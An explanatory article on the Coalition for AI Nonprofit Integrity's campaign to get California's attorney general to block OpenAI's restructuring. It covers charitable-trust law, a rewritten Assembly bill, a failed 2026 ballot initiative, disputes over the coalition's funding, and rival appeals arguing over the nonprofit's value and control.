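# The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity's appeals to California Attorney General Rob Bonta over OpenAI's restructuring

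## Why could a state attorney general block OpenAI's restructuring?

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a small California nonprofit formed in January 2025, campaigned for the state to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from moving assets and control out of its founding charity. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control. That October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, allowed a revised restructuring to proceed with conditions.

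Bonta and Jennings, as their states' chief lawyers, had a say over OpenAI because a charity controlled it, and a charity's directors hold its property for a stated purpose that they cannot simply drop. State attorneys general have no general power to tell a company how to arrange its shares and boards.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, Inc. began as a Delaware nonprofit corporation on 8 December 2015. Its first address was in Mountain View, California, according to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with the state's charity regulator. Its tax return for 2024 lists an address in San Francisco. Its certificate of incorporation, which some sources call its articles, gave it the purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and ruled out "the private gain of any person". In 2020 OpenAI restated its purpose as ensuring that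 artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's founders expected donations to fund the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta from the company's lawyers, says this failed because computing power cost too much. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. To cover the cost, the nonprofit's board created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that could take investors' money. It was a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn up to a limit and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times what they had put in.

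The nonprofit moved assets into this subsidiary. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists them as the staff, the work done until then, most of the operations and the computing resources. The petition came from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups that is separate from CANI. OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit received in return a capped equity stake worth the fair market value of those assets, as determined by an independent valuation. The nonprofit also kept its claim to profits above the cap, and its board controlled the subsidiary. From 2019 on, the charity therefore had both a financial claim on the business and the power to govern it.

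OpenAI's original plan would have taken away the nonprofit's power to govern the subsidiary. OpenAI published the plan on 27 December 2024, about three months after the first press reports. The subsidiary would become a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares in it and hire staff to pursue charitable projects in health care, education and science.

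Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure and attached deadlines to their funding. A $6.6 billion round in October 2024 reportedly gave OpenAI two years to become a for-profit business before the investment turned into debt. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to collect the full $40 billion from its next round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

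On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plan and said the nonprofit would control the subsidiary, which would still become a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the subsidiary's directors, the power to remove them at any time, and a right of consent over a sale or a change of mission. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's lawyers, writing ten days after the announcement, attributed it to the board's own deliberation, along with talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. The two accounts are compatible, and neither credits CANI with a role.

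OpenAI completed the revised restructuring, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also got a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. The restructuring removed the profit cap, so all shareholders now share gains in proportion to their holdings, and the nonprofit no longer has a claim to everything above the cap. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company but appoints its whole board, through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. Its stake has since made it the largest charity in the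 United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

### How a charitable trust works

The legal duty at issue starts with Article FIFTH of OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate, which declares that the corporation's property "is irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE hereof", meaning the AI research purpose described above. No part of the income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If the charity closed, whatever remained after its debts were paid would have to go to another charity, or to a government for a public purpose.

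California's courts treat such a promise as binding on the property itself. In a 1953 case about the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society, the state's Supreme Court held that a charity accepts assets as though a donor had expressly limited their use to the charity's declared purpose. Lawyers call this a charitable trust, and it requires no separate trust deed. The directors may buy, sell and invest the assets, but they may not use them for another purpose, even by unanimous vote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), a legal commentary on the original plan, adds that a charity may abandon its purposes only under specific conditions. OpenAI and its critics disagree sharply about whether OpenAI's plans broke this duty.

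It is hard to see who can hold a charity's directors to these obligations. OpenAI, Inc. has no stock, so it has no shareholders who could sue, as an ordinary company does. The bylaws it filed in California in 2017 made the sitting directors its only members and gave the members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so the board answered to itself. The charity is meant to benefit all of humanity, but members of the public can seldom sue over a charity's assets, because each has no more at stake than anyone else. A private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, applied to do that, and Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025.

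That leaves the attorney general to enforce the duty on the public's behalf. In 1964, California's Supreme Court described the office as having "primary responsibility for the enforcement of charitable trusts". Delaware's attorney general likewise represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations, and Jennings's office identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

California gives its attorney general fairly ordinary tools for the job. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the state legislature's adviser on policy and budgets, set them out when it reviewed a proposed ballot measure on charities:

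- Most charities must register with the attorney general's department and report to it every year.
- The department reviews and investigates their operations and transactions.
- It can bring an enforcement action against a charity that breaks the law, for instance by using money improperly.
- A charity must notify the department, or in some cases get its consent, before it closes, merges or transfers substantially all its assets. The department may look for an independent appraisal of what those assets are worth.

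The attorney general may also question people under oath and demand their books during an investigation, under a section of the state's Government Code that EyesOnOpenAI quoted in its *Petition for Attorney General Action*. Bonta's office was investigating before OpenAI had published any plan. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin wrote to the company on 6 December 2024. He cited the dedication of its assets and asked it to explain by 8 January how it meant to restructure, what it would transfer out of the nonprofit and what its assets were worth.

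The two attorneys general ultimately gave OpenAI something narrower than approval, although Goldman wrote that it needed approval from both and much of the coverage used that word. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he and OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025, Bonta agreed that he "shall not object"; Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection. To block the transaction, an attorney general would ask a court to halt it, as EyesOnOpenAI had petitioned Bonta to do. Bonta might have lost. But a lawsuit takes time, and OpenAI had tens of billions of dollars depending on a year-end deadline, so the prospect of a lawsuit probably gave both offices much of their bargaining power.

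### Why two states had a say

Delaware was involved because OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's inner workings, such as how it adopts bylaws and holds meetings. Delaware law also sets the duties of care and loyalty that the nonprofit's directors owe. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert, and brought in an outside law firm and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her spokesperson Mat Marshall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that state intervention of this kind "does not happen often", and that when it does, it usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals.

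California's law on the supervision of charities covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. *Petition for Attorney General Action* argued that this gave Bonta authority over OpenAI's assets regardless of what Delaware did. It reasoned that the internal affairs doctrine yields when another state has a "more significant relationship" to the matter, as California did because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets while working there.

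OpenAI never seriously contested Bonta's authority. Its lawyers told him in May 2025 that arguing over it, or over which state's law applied, would serve no purpose while the company was cooperating with both offices. By October OpenAI had signed a statement that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California". No court had to rule on which state would prevail in a conflict, because Bonta and Jennings worked together. In practice, OpenAI had to satisfy both, because settling with only one would have left the other free to sue.

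### Loss of value and loss of control

A charity can lose out in a restructuring in two distinct ways. In an invented example, a charity owns a clinic worth $10 million, and its directors vote to sell it for $4 million to a company they own.

The charity has lost $6 million in value. An attorney general can order an appraisal, go to court and make the company pay the difference. The charity then has $10 million in cash instead of a $10 million clinic. But the company still decides which patients the clinic treats, what it charges them and whether it opens at night. The charity can offer to pay poor patients' bills, but it cannot make the clinic treat them. How much this matters depends on the charity's purpose. If the purpose was health care for the town in general, the charity can use the money to provide it somewhere else. But the money does not replace control of the clinic if the purpose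 was to make sure that this clinic served people who could not pay.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the charity keeps the right to appoint the clinic's managers and sells the company only the right to the profits, again for too little. It still runs the clinic, but it has less money than it should.

OpenAI originally planned to compensate the nonprofit with shares "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". People who distrusted that valuation could argue for a higher one. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought whoever took control should pay the charity a premium for it, which he put at $30 billion or more. The NZ Herald reported that Musk's lawyer wanted outside investors to be able to bid for the nonprofit's stake. There was a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s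 and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

A higher price would not have kept the nonprofit in control of OpenAI. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company's conduct affects. Under the original plan, OpenAI's mission would have been at best one of three interests weighed by a board over which the nonprofit had no power. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which former OpenAI employees, scholars and others sent to both attorneys general in April 2025, focused on this loss of control. It argued that the charity exists to influence how AGI turns out, so its purpose requires control over AGI's development. Goldman contrasted the signatories with EyesOnOpenAI, whose petition she read as mainly about fair market value. That contrast is a bit too sharp,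 as the petition also criticised the loss of control.

OpenAI's lawyers relied on the same distinction after the company changed course. In May 2025 they told Bonta that the valuation EyesOnOpenAI wanted was unnecessary because it assumed a change of control that would not happen. That does not quite follow, because the nonprofit was still going to exchange its capped stake, and its claim to all profits above the cap, for ordinary shares. The number of shares it should get depended on the value of what it was giving up, regardless of who appointed the board.

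## What did CANI ask for, and who is behind it?

CANI wanted California to keep OpenAI's assets in charitable use. Over about a year, it appealed to Bonta, sponsored a bill in the state legislature and backed a ballot initiative, but did not get the law changed.

CANI reportedly wrote to Bonta in April 2025, asking him to block OpenAI from moving assets into a corporation. EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain also wrote to him that month. CANI's letter does not appear to be publicly available, and Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal aimed at its for-profit plans* (2025), a 1 May news story about CANI, covers the other two groups' appeals but mentions none from CANI. The letter's signatories and legal grounds are therefore unclear.

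CANI's website called for OpenAI's hundreds of billions of dollars in assets to go to nonprofit purposes. Its spokesperson, Becky Warren, told Politico that an organization founded to build human-level AI for everyone's benefit "should remain true to that mission". Neither statement makes clear whether CANI would have accepted a fair price for the nonprofit's control of the company or wanted the nonprofit to keep control regardless of price.

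### Assembly Bill 501

CANI also sponsored Assembly Bill 501, which Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced in February 2025. Bonta could decline a written request to use his existing powers, but a statute would have left him less choice. According to Politico, the first version of the bill would have complicated OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure and might have halted it.

Papan suddenly rewrote that version about a month later, in March, saying she needed more time to work on it. The bill ended up dealing with aircraft liens, which are creditors' claims on planes for unpaid debts, and had nothing to do with OpenAI. California legislators often put unrelated text into existing bills. Papan's explanation leaves open whether anyone pressed her to drop the original.

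### The ballot initiative and its legal claims

Bonta had made his decision by the end of 2025, and he said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. CANI then turned to California voters, who can enact a statute themselves if enough of them sign a petition to put it on the ballot.

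Poornima Ramarao filed the initiative on 1 December 2025. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and became a whistleblower over how it used copyrighted material, according to The Sacramento Bee (2025). He died in November 2024. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) names CANI as her co-filer, but state documents list Ramarao as the only proponent.

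On 5 January 2026 Ramarao submitted an amended text, the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (2026). At 52 pages, it is the fullest legal statement connected with CANI. It may differ from what CANI told Bonta the previous April, because OpenAI had since changed its plan. The text doesn't mention OpenAI or CANI, but its findings closely describe OpenAI's situation, including a mission of benefiting "humanity" and a nonprofit that controls a public benefit corporation by appointing its board.

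The findings start with two points of existing charitable-trust law: the attorney general represents the public, and a charity's duties stay attached to its assets however its corporate form changes. The attorney general's role is based on *parens patriae*, a doctrine under which the state protects people who cannot protect their own interests.

Under another of the initiative's findings, when a nonprofit keeps control of a company to make sure it follows the mission, "the control relationship itself constitutes a charitable asset". Giving up that control, or diluting it without safeguards, would count as wasting charitable assets. The initiative would have required a nonprofit to get a court's approval before giving up control. A fair price would not have been enough; the court would also have had to find that the transfer served the mission and that other adequate protections were in place.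 In effect, this treats loss of control as a harm separate from loss of value. Ramarao presents this as consistent with existing charitable-trust principles, but a drafter's findings are assertions, and no court has tested this one in OpenAI's case.

The findings also describe the existing means of enforcement as "sound in principle" but insufficient in practice, and say that existing law "was not designed to address" the opportunities for fraud that new corporate structures create. OpenAI could have quoted that against anyone who argued that the law already forbade its restructuring. But the findings are compatible with that argument, because a legal duty can go unenforced if one official decides whether to sue.

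The initiative would have ended that dependence on one official. It would have let any California resident sue to enforce it, along with donors, current and former employees, and anyone who stood to benefit from the organization's promises, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. A plaintiff would have had to give the state 60 days' notice, and could not have gone ahead if the state was already pursuing the same case. Successful plaintiffs would have received between 25% and 50% of any penalties or other money recovered, plus their legal fees. Rewards of that size would have encouraged lawsuits, probably including some weak ones, because a defendant could recover its costs only if the case was frivolous or without foundation.

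### Whom the initiative covered and what its board could do

The amended text applied to a "Charitable Research Organization" that had gone through a "Conversion". The first term meant a nonprofit that had been exempt from federal income tax as a charity, had registered with California's attorney general or held charitable assets in the state, and had engaged in research or technology creation. A conversion included becoming a for-profit, transferring substantial assets to one, or setting up a structure in which the nonprofit kept control of one. The text therefore covered OpenAI even though its nonprofit had stayed in charge. It would also have applied to the for-profit company and to anyone who had received more than $100 million in charitable assets from the nonprofit.

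A new state agency, the California Charitable Trust Oversight Board, would have supervised these organizations. Its seven members would have come mainly from a list of at least 30 people vetted by a committee of academics, nonprofit-law experts, and staff from groups working on subjects such as AI safety and existential risk.

The board would first have decided what each organization had to do to keep its promises. These "Public Benefit Commitments" included the charter and written public statements about using the technology for the public's benefit, so OpenAI's blog posts could have become enforceable. Anyone could have proposed a standard, and the board would have adopted the best proposal or combined several, choosing the organization's own version in a tie. Ramarao would have had the board consider a very wide range of public interests, including physical safety, national security, environmental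 sustainability and the fair distribution of economic gains. However, the standards would have had to be feasible and reasonably necessary to fulfil the organization's own commitments.

Each organization would have needed a certificate of compliance, renewed every year. Five of the board's seven members could have revoked it, normally after giving the organization at least 60 days to fix the problem. Five members could also have issued an emergency order to halt an activity or suspend a technology. The order would have lapsed after ten days unless the board went to court to extend it.

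For an AI developer, the most far-reaching power was the review of new capabilities. A company would have had to get the board's agreement before it:

- trained a significantly more capable system;
- released a system to a substantially larger population;
- acquired much more computing power than it had.

The board would normally have had 90 days to decide. It could have refused a certified company if it found unacceptable risks, inadequate safety measures or a conflict with the mission, or if the expansion "would not be in the public interest". A company that went ahead without permission could have had to pay up to $10 million per violation, plus any commercial benefit from the expansion.

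This amounts to a licensing system for frontier AI, but only for companies that had been charities or had taken over a charity's assets. A rival without that history, such as Musk's company xAI, could have trained an equally powerful model without asking the board. The distinction makes sense under charitable-trust law, because OpenAI made promises that its rivals did not. It makes less sense as a way to reduce the risks of AI, since a model built by an ordinary company can be just as dangerous.

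The initiative would also have required at least three-quarters of the nonprofit's directors to be independent of the company, and allowed no more than one to sit on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. OpenAI would therefore have had to replace most of one board or the other. One section of the initiative gave it 18 months to do so, but another gave it 12.

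A company that separated from its nonprofit without a court's approval would have had to pay a "Charitable Asset Recapture Fee" of at least the market value of all the charitable assets involved. For OpenAI, the fee would have exceeded $100 billion, judging by the value of the Foundation's shares. But the fee was to be a term of a company's agreement with the attorney general, and OpenAI had already signed its agreement. It is uncertain whether the state could have added the fee afterwards.

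### How the amended text treated past conversions

The first version of the initiative was aimed more directly at undoing OpenAI's restructuring. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* summarises it, and the main differences are these:

| | First text, December 2025 | Amended text, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Seven to nine members, within the state Department of Justice | Seven members, in a separate state agency |
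| Membership | Includes a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and three authors of proposals on how organizations should fulfil their missions | Five elected state officials make the appointments, mainly from a vetted list |
| Former employees of a covered organization | Up to two seats | Ineligible for five years after leaving |
| Minimum size | More than $1 billion in assets | None for an organization that has converted |
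| Past conversions | Board could reverse those since 1 January 2024 | No power for the board to reverse them; new duties apply |

The last row matters most, because the first text would have let the board reverse OpenAI's recapitalization. The amended text lets a court cancel only transactions that violate the new law, and the recapitalization could hardly have violated it, since it was completed a year before the vote. Ramarao gave no reason for the change in the amended filing. The drafters may have concluded that a court would not let a state board reverse a completed deal in which investors held shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

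The amended text still covered any organization that "has undergone" a conversion, and it would have turned existing agreements with the attorney general into statutory obligations. These would have included OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with Bonta, with penalties of up to $5 million for each violation and any ambiguity read in favour of the charitable mission. Changing the memorandum's terms would have required the consent of Bonta, the board and a court. The drafters evidently expected a legal challenge over past conversions, as Ramarao includes a clause that would keep the law in force for future conversions if a court struck down its application to past ones.

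The amended wording dropped the $1 billion minimum, so a small nonprofit laboratory that transferred most of its patents to a start-up would have needed the same yearly certificate as OpenAI.

### The signature drive

State law requires the attorney general to write the title and summary that appear on an initiative petition, so Bonta had to describe a measure that would have tightened his own agreement with OpenAI. His text of 4 February 2026, *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities*, is neutral in tone and omits the word "fraud", which Ramarao had put in her title. It covers the board, the independent directors and the review of AI capabilities, but not the private lawsuits or the recapture fee. The state's fiscal analysts estimated the cost at millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, generally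 covered by fees and penalties.

Ramarao then had 180 days to collect 546,651 signatures, equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022. The California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026) gave 3 August as the deadline. But for the November 2026 ballot, the state recommended that campaigns submit signatures by 17 April, ten weeks after Bonta issued the title, to allow time for checking.

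Ramarao did not get enough signatures. On 14 August, the Secretary of State's office told county election officials in a memo, *Initiative*, that her petition had failed (Hackeling, 2026). The state's notices do not give the total, but it was probably far below the requirement. On its list of failed measures, the Secretary of State's office notes when a campaign reports having a quarter of the required signatures, and there is no such note for hers (California Secretary of State, 2026).

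This is weak evidence of what voters thought of the idea. Ten other initiatives on the same list failed that summer, and only one of them had reported collecting a quarter of its required signatures. Getting on the ballot is usually expensive. According to Ballotpedia, campaigns spent an average of $15.08 per required signature in 2024. At that rate, this initiative would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign's website carried an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Vitalik Buterin, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for money.

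### The dispute over CANI's backers

OpenAI had suspected since the spring of 2025 that Musk might be behind CANI. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom, wrote to the group to ask who funded it and to request a meeting with its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner. O'Leary accused Musk of a "coordinated campaign" against OpenAI and said several of CANI's public positions echoed "themes and language" from that campaign.

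"The coalition is not funded by Elon Musk," Warren told Politico. She called CANI a grassroots organization and named two of its funders: Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor who has supported legal protections for AI whistleblowers, and Balaji's family. CANI's agent in state filings was a lawyer at Nielsen Merksamer, a prominent law firm. The group was too new to have filed a tax return, which might have disclosed more about its funding.

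The involvement of Balaji's family links CANI indirectly to Musk. Balaji's relatives believe he was murdered, although the police found otherwise. They have asked Musk to investigate, and he has publicly questioned whether the death was a suicide. But this shared suspicion is not evidence that Musk paid for a campaign about charity law, and Politico found no other definite indication of a link.

O'Leary's point about similar language is not strong evidence either, because anyone who objected to the restructuring would start from the same founding documents and the same law. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reports that the EyesOnOpenAI petition also accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be "diverted for private profit". The initiative campaign's open letter also counts somewhat against secret funding, because a group that already had Musk's money would have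 had less reason to ask him for it in public. But the letter does show that the campaign would have welcomed his support.

OpenAI subpoenaed CANI, and in July 2025 it complained about the group to the Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces California's rules on campaign finance and lobbying. The commission dismissed the complaint for insufficient evidence. Warren's denial has therefore not been disproved, but it is not a full account of who funded CANI. OpenAI also subpoenaed other critics in litigation tied to the restructuring, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other nonprofits are uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation.

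Warren said that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, among others, had supported CANI. In Politico's account, she did not specify what form their support took, and endorsing a principle or a bill is a smaller commitment than joining or funding an organization. Two named funders and a list of prominent supporters are not enough to show whether CANI was a broad movement or a few committed people with a law firm.

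CANI's funding has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke its duties as a charity. The 2015 certificate dedicates the nonprofit's property to its purposes, and a judge would have to interpret that wording even if Musk had paid for the entire brief.

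## How strong were the legal arguments, and how did the other appeals differ?

The best argument against OpenAI's original plan was that the nonprofit could not give up control of the company at any price. No court tested it, because OpenAI dropped the plan first. Claims that OpenAI had already broken its duties as a charity were harder to prove, since they depended on valuations and board records that outsiders had not seen.

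CANI was a latecomer among the groups that wrote to the attorneys general. Public Citizen sent its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* in September 2024. It wrote to both attorneys general that December, in *OpenAI's For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, and again in September 2025, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. Meta, an OpenAI competitor, also wrote to Bonta, according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too*. EyesOnOpenAI sent him the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) about ten weeks before its *Petition for Attorney General Action*. Not For Private Gain followed two weeks after the petition.

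| Appeal | Date | Addressee | Main legal ground | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 30 September 2024 | Bonta | A converting charity's assets must stay charitable | More than $30 billion for charity, and limits on private control of AGI |
| Meta | 12 December 2024 | Bonta | Unfair use of charitable status to build a business | Block the conversion |
| Public Citizen | 17 December 2024 | Both | The nonprofit had failed its mission and could not bargain for itself | Payment to a new, independent charity |
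| EyesOnOpenAI, letter | 29 January 2025 | Bonta | Charitable trust | Investigate, and block the plan until the assets are safe |
| EyesOnOpenAI, petition | 9 April 2025 | Bonta | Charitable trust and federal tax exemption | A lawsuit, and at least $97.4 billion for independent charities |
| Not For Private Gain | 23 April 2025 | Both | Directors' duty to the charity's purpose | Keep the nonprofit in control |
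| Public Citizen | 12 September 2025 | Both | The business controlled the nonprofit | Dissolve the nonprofit, or at least pay other charities |

CANI is absent from the table because the text of its April 2025 letter is not public.

Meta's complaint was mainly about fairness. The Markup reports that Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could enjoy a charity's tax status until they began to make money. EyesOnOpenAI took up the same point in January. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misused any particular asset. Meta also had an obvious interest in slowing a rival.

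### The argument about value

EyesOnOpenAI wanted Bonta to investigate with forensic accountants and then sue. It wanted a court to freeze the restructuring until there was a full account of what the charity had received, spent and built. The assets would then go to charities independent of OpenAI that could pursue its original purposes.

The $300 billion figure in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* was the valuation of the whole company. EyesOnOpenAI asked for the charity's assets to be valued at $97.4 billion or more. The charity could have claimed the full $300 billion only if the charitable trust still owned all of the business's assets, and Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion of its own money.

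Musk and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham, citing a news report that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. That reported condition suggests he wanted to obstruct the restructuring, but a hostile offer can still be evidence of the assets' value if the bidders would have had to pay it.

Public Citizen instead based its figure on the extra amount buyers pay to get control of a company. Weissman wrote in the *Fourth Letter* that this is normally 20% to 30% of the company's value, and 20% of OpenAI's reported $150 billion valuation was $30 billion. He thought the true figure was higher, because the new controllers would be free to run the business for profit. He also said the nonprofit should get a separate payment for its claim to profits above the cap.

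A year later OpenAI was offering the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion. Public Citizen replied that OpenAI owed at least the difference between its current valuation, about $500 billion, and what it would be worth with the cap still in place. This comparison is sensible but hard to make, because the valuation had risen from $86 billion in less than two years and Weissman offered no way to tell how much of the rise came from removing the cap rather than from better products.

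### The health-care conversions of the 1990s

California had previously made charities account for their value. In the 1980s and 1990s, many nonprofit health insurers and hospitals around the country became for-profit companies. Usually, the company settled by giving a new foundation stock and cash equal to the value of the charity's assets, and could then pursue profit freely. The San Francisco Foundation letter counts more than 60 of these foundations, which started with about $10 billion in total.

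Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in January 1993. Under pressure from the attorney general and the Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, it agreed to fund the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. Another insurer, Health Net, had to fund the California Wellness Foundation when it became a for-profit company. The heads of the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which had both benefited from this precedent, signed the 2025 petition asking Bonta to repeat it. OpenAI had recruited a former chief executive of the Endowment, Robert Ross, to advise on its charitable work.

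OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison with Blue Cross, arguing that the nonprofit was not converting and that the state had relied on statutes that apply only to charities running health facilities. The first argument was fair once OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The second is less convincing, because the legislature passed the law requiring the attorney general's written consent in 1996, three years after the WellPoint transfer. However, a regulator supervised Blue Cross's business, whereas no state agency licensed AI developers, so Bonta had less leverage over OpenAI.

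A bigger difference is the charities' purposes. Blue Cross gave up its business for money, which the new foundations could spend on health care. If OpenAI's case were the same, its nonprofit could have sold control for a high enough price. The precedent therefore supports the argument about value but weakens the argument that control was not for sale.

### The argument about control

The argument for keeping nonprofit control started from a rule in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision. Some of the college's trustees had sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. Both kinds of school train doctors, but the court held that charities must use contributions "only for the purposes for which they were received in trust", and let the suit proceed. EyesOnOpenAI and Not For Private Gain both quoted this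 passage. EyesOnOpenAI also cited *Holt* to support Bonta's authority to enforce charitable trusts. *Holt* also implies that a dissenting member of OpenAI's nonprofit board could have sued without waiting for Bonta.

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) is an even closer match. A charity that had long run a hospital wanted to spend its assets on medical clinics, and a California appeals court refused to allow it, because "the issue is not the desirability of the new use". Under OpenAI's original plan, its nonprofit would similarly have stopped overseeing AI development and started funding health care, education and science. OpenAI's lawyers did not mention *Holt* or *Queen of Angels* in their reply to the petition. They tried to distinguish three other cases, which involved fraudulent fundraising or charities handing property to their own members.

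Not For Private Gain applied the rule to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The signatories argued that no amount of money could buy the same influence elsewhere, because OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns one technology and the nonprofit controlled one of the few organizations that might build it. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. The court found that even a premium price would be inadequate. That decision doesn't bind courts in California or Delaware, and it relied on unusually close ties between the trust and the company.

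The letter also warned Bonta and Jennings that they would lose enforcement power. They could enforce the duties of a charity's directors, but only shareholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. Shareholders who sued would usually want more profit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in May 2023 that nonprofit control, capped profits and a mostly independent board kept the company focused on its mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024.

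OpenAI's main defence was that it needed capital. Its lawyers wrote in May 2025 that without it, for-profit rivals with no charitable mission would overtake the company. This is a serious point, because a charity gains little from controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind. Not For Private Gain had already replied that this argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first, and that the main reason to believe this was the nonprofit control OpenAI wanted to remove. The signatories also saw no reason why investors who disliked the profit cap needed the nonprofit to give up control. The eventual deal supports this second point, since it removed the cap and left the nonprofit formally in charge.

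The control argument had a weakness, because OpenAI's certificate does not require the nonprofit to run a company, or even to build AGI. Not For Private Gain itself quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that building AGI was not the true mission. A judge might therefore have let the directors sell control if they had spent the proceeds on making AGI safe and widely beneficial. OpenAI instead proposed to spend them on general good causes, which made its position harder to defend.

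Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, signed the letter with nine other former employees and three Nobel laureates, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat. Lessig, one of CANI's funders, also signed, as did Hinton and Russell, whom CANI named as supporters. They evidently accepted the argument about control, but their signatures don't show that CANI used it in its own letter.

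### Public Citizen's case for a new charity

Public Citizen's Weissman argued that, in practice, the business had controlled the nonprofit since November 2023. That month the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after pressure from staff and Microsoft, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

In his December 2024 letter, Weissman concluded that the nonprofit could not negotiate a fair price. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board, so he would be on both sides of the deal. OpenAI had also discussed giving him shares, reportedly 7% of the company, although Altman denied that figure. The nonprofit had apparently accepted the investors' two-year deadline, which gave up its bargaining power before talks began. Weissman wanted the payment to go to a new charity with no ties to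 OpenAI.

Delaware law offered a way to force this, because the state's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse of its corporate powers". Revocation would end OpenAI, Inc., and its remaining assets would pass to another charity or a government. But Delaware courts have reserved revocation for serious and persistent abuse. Jennings would have had to prove that the nonprofit was failing at its purpose, not merely that its directors were too close to Altman.

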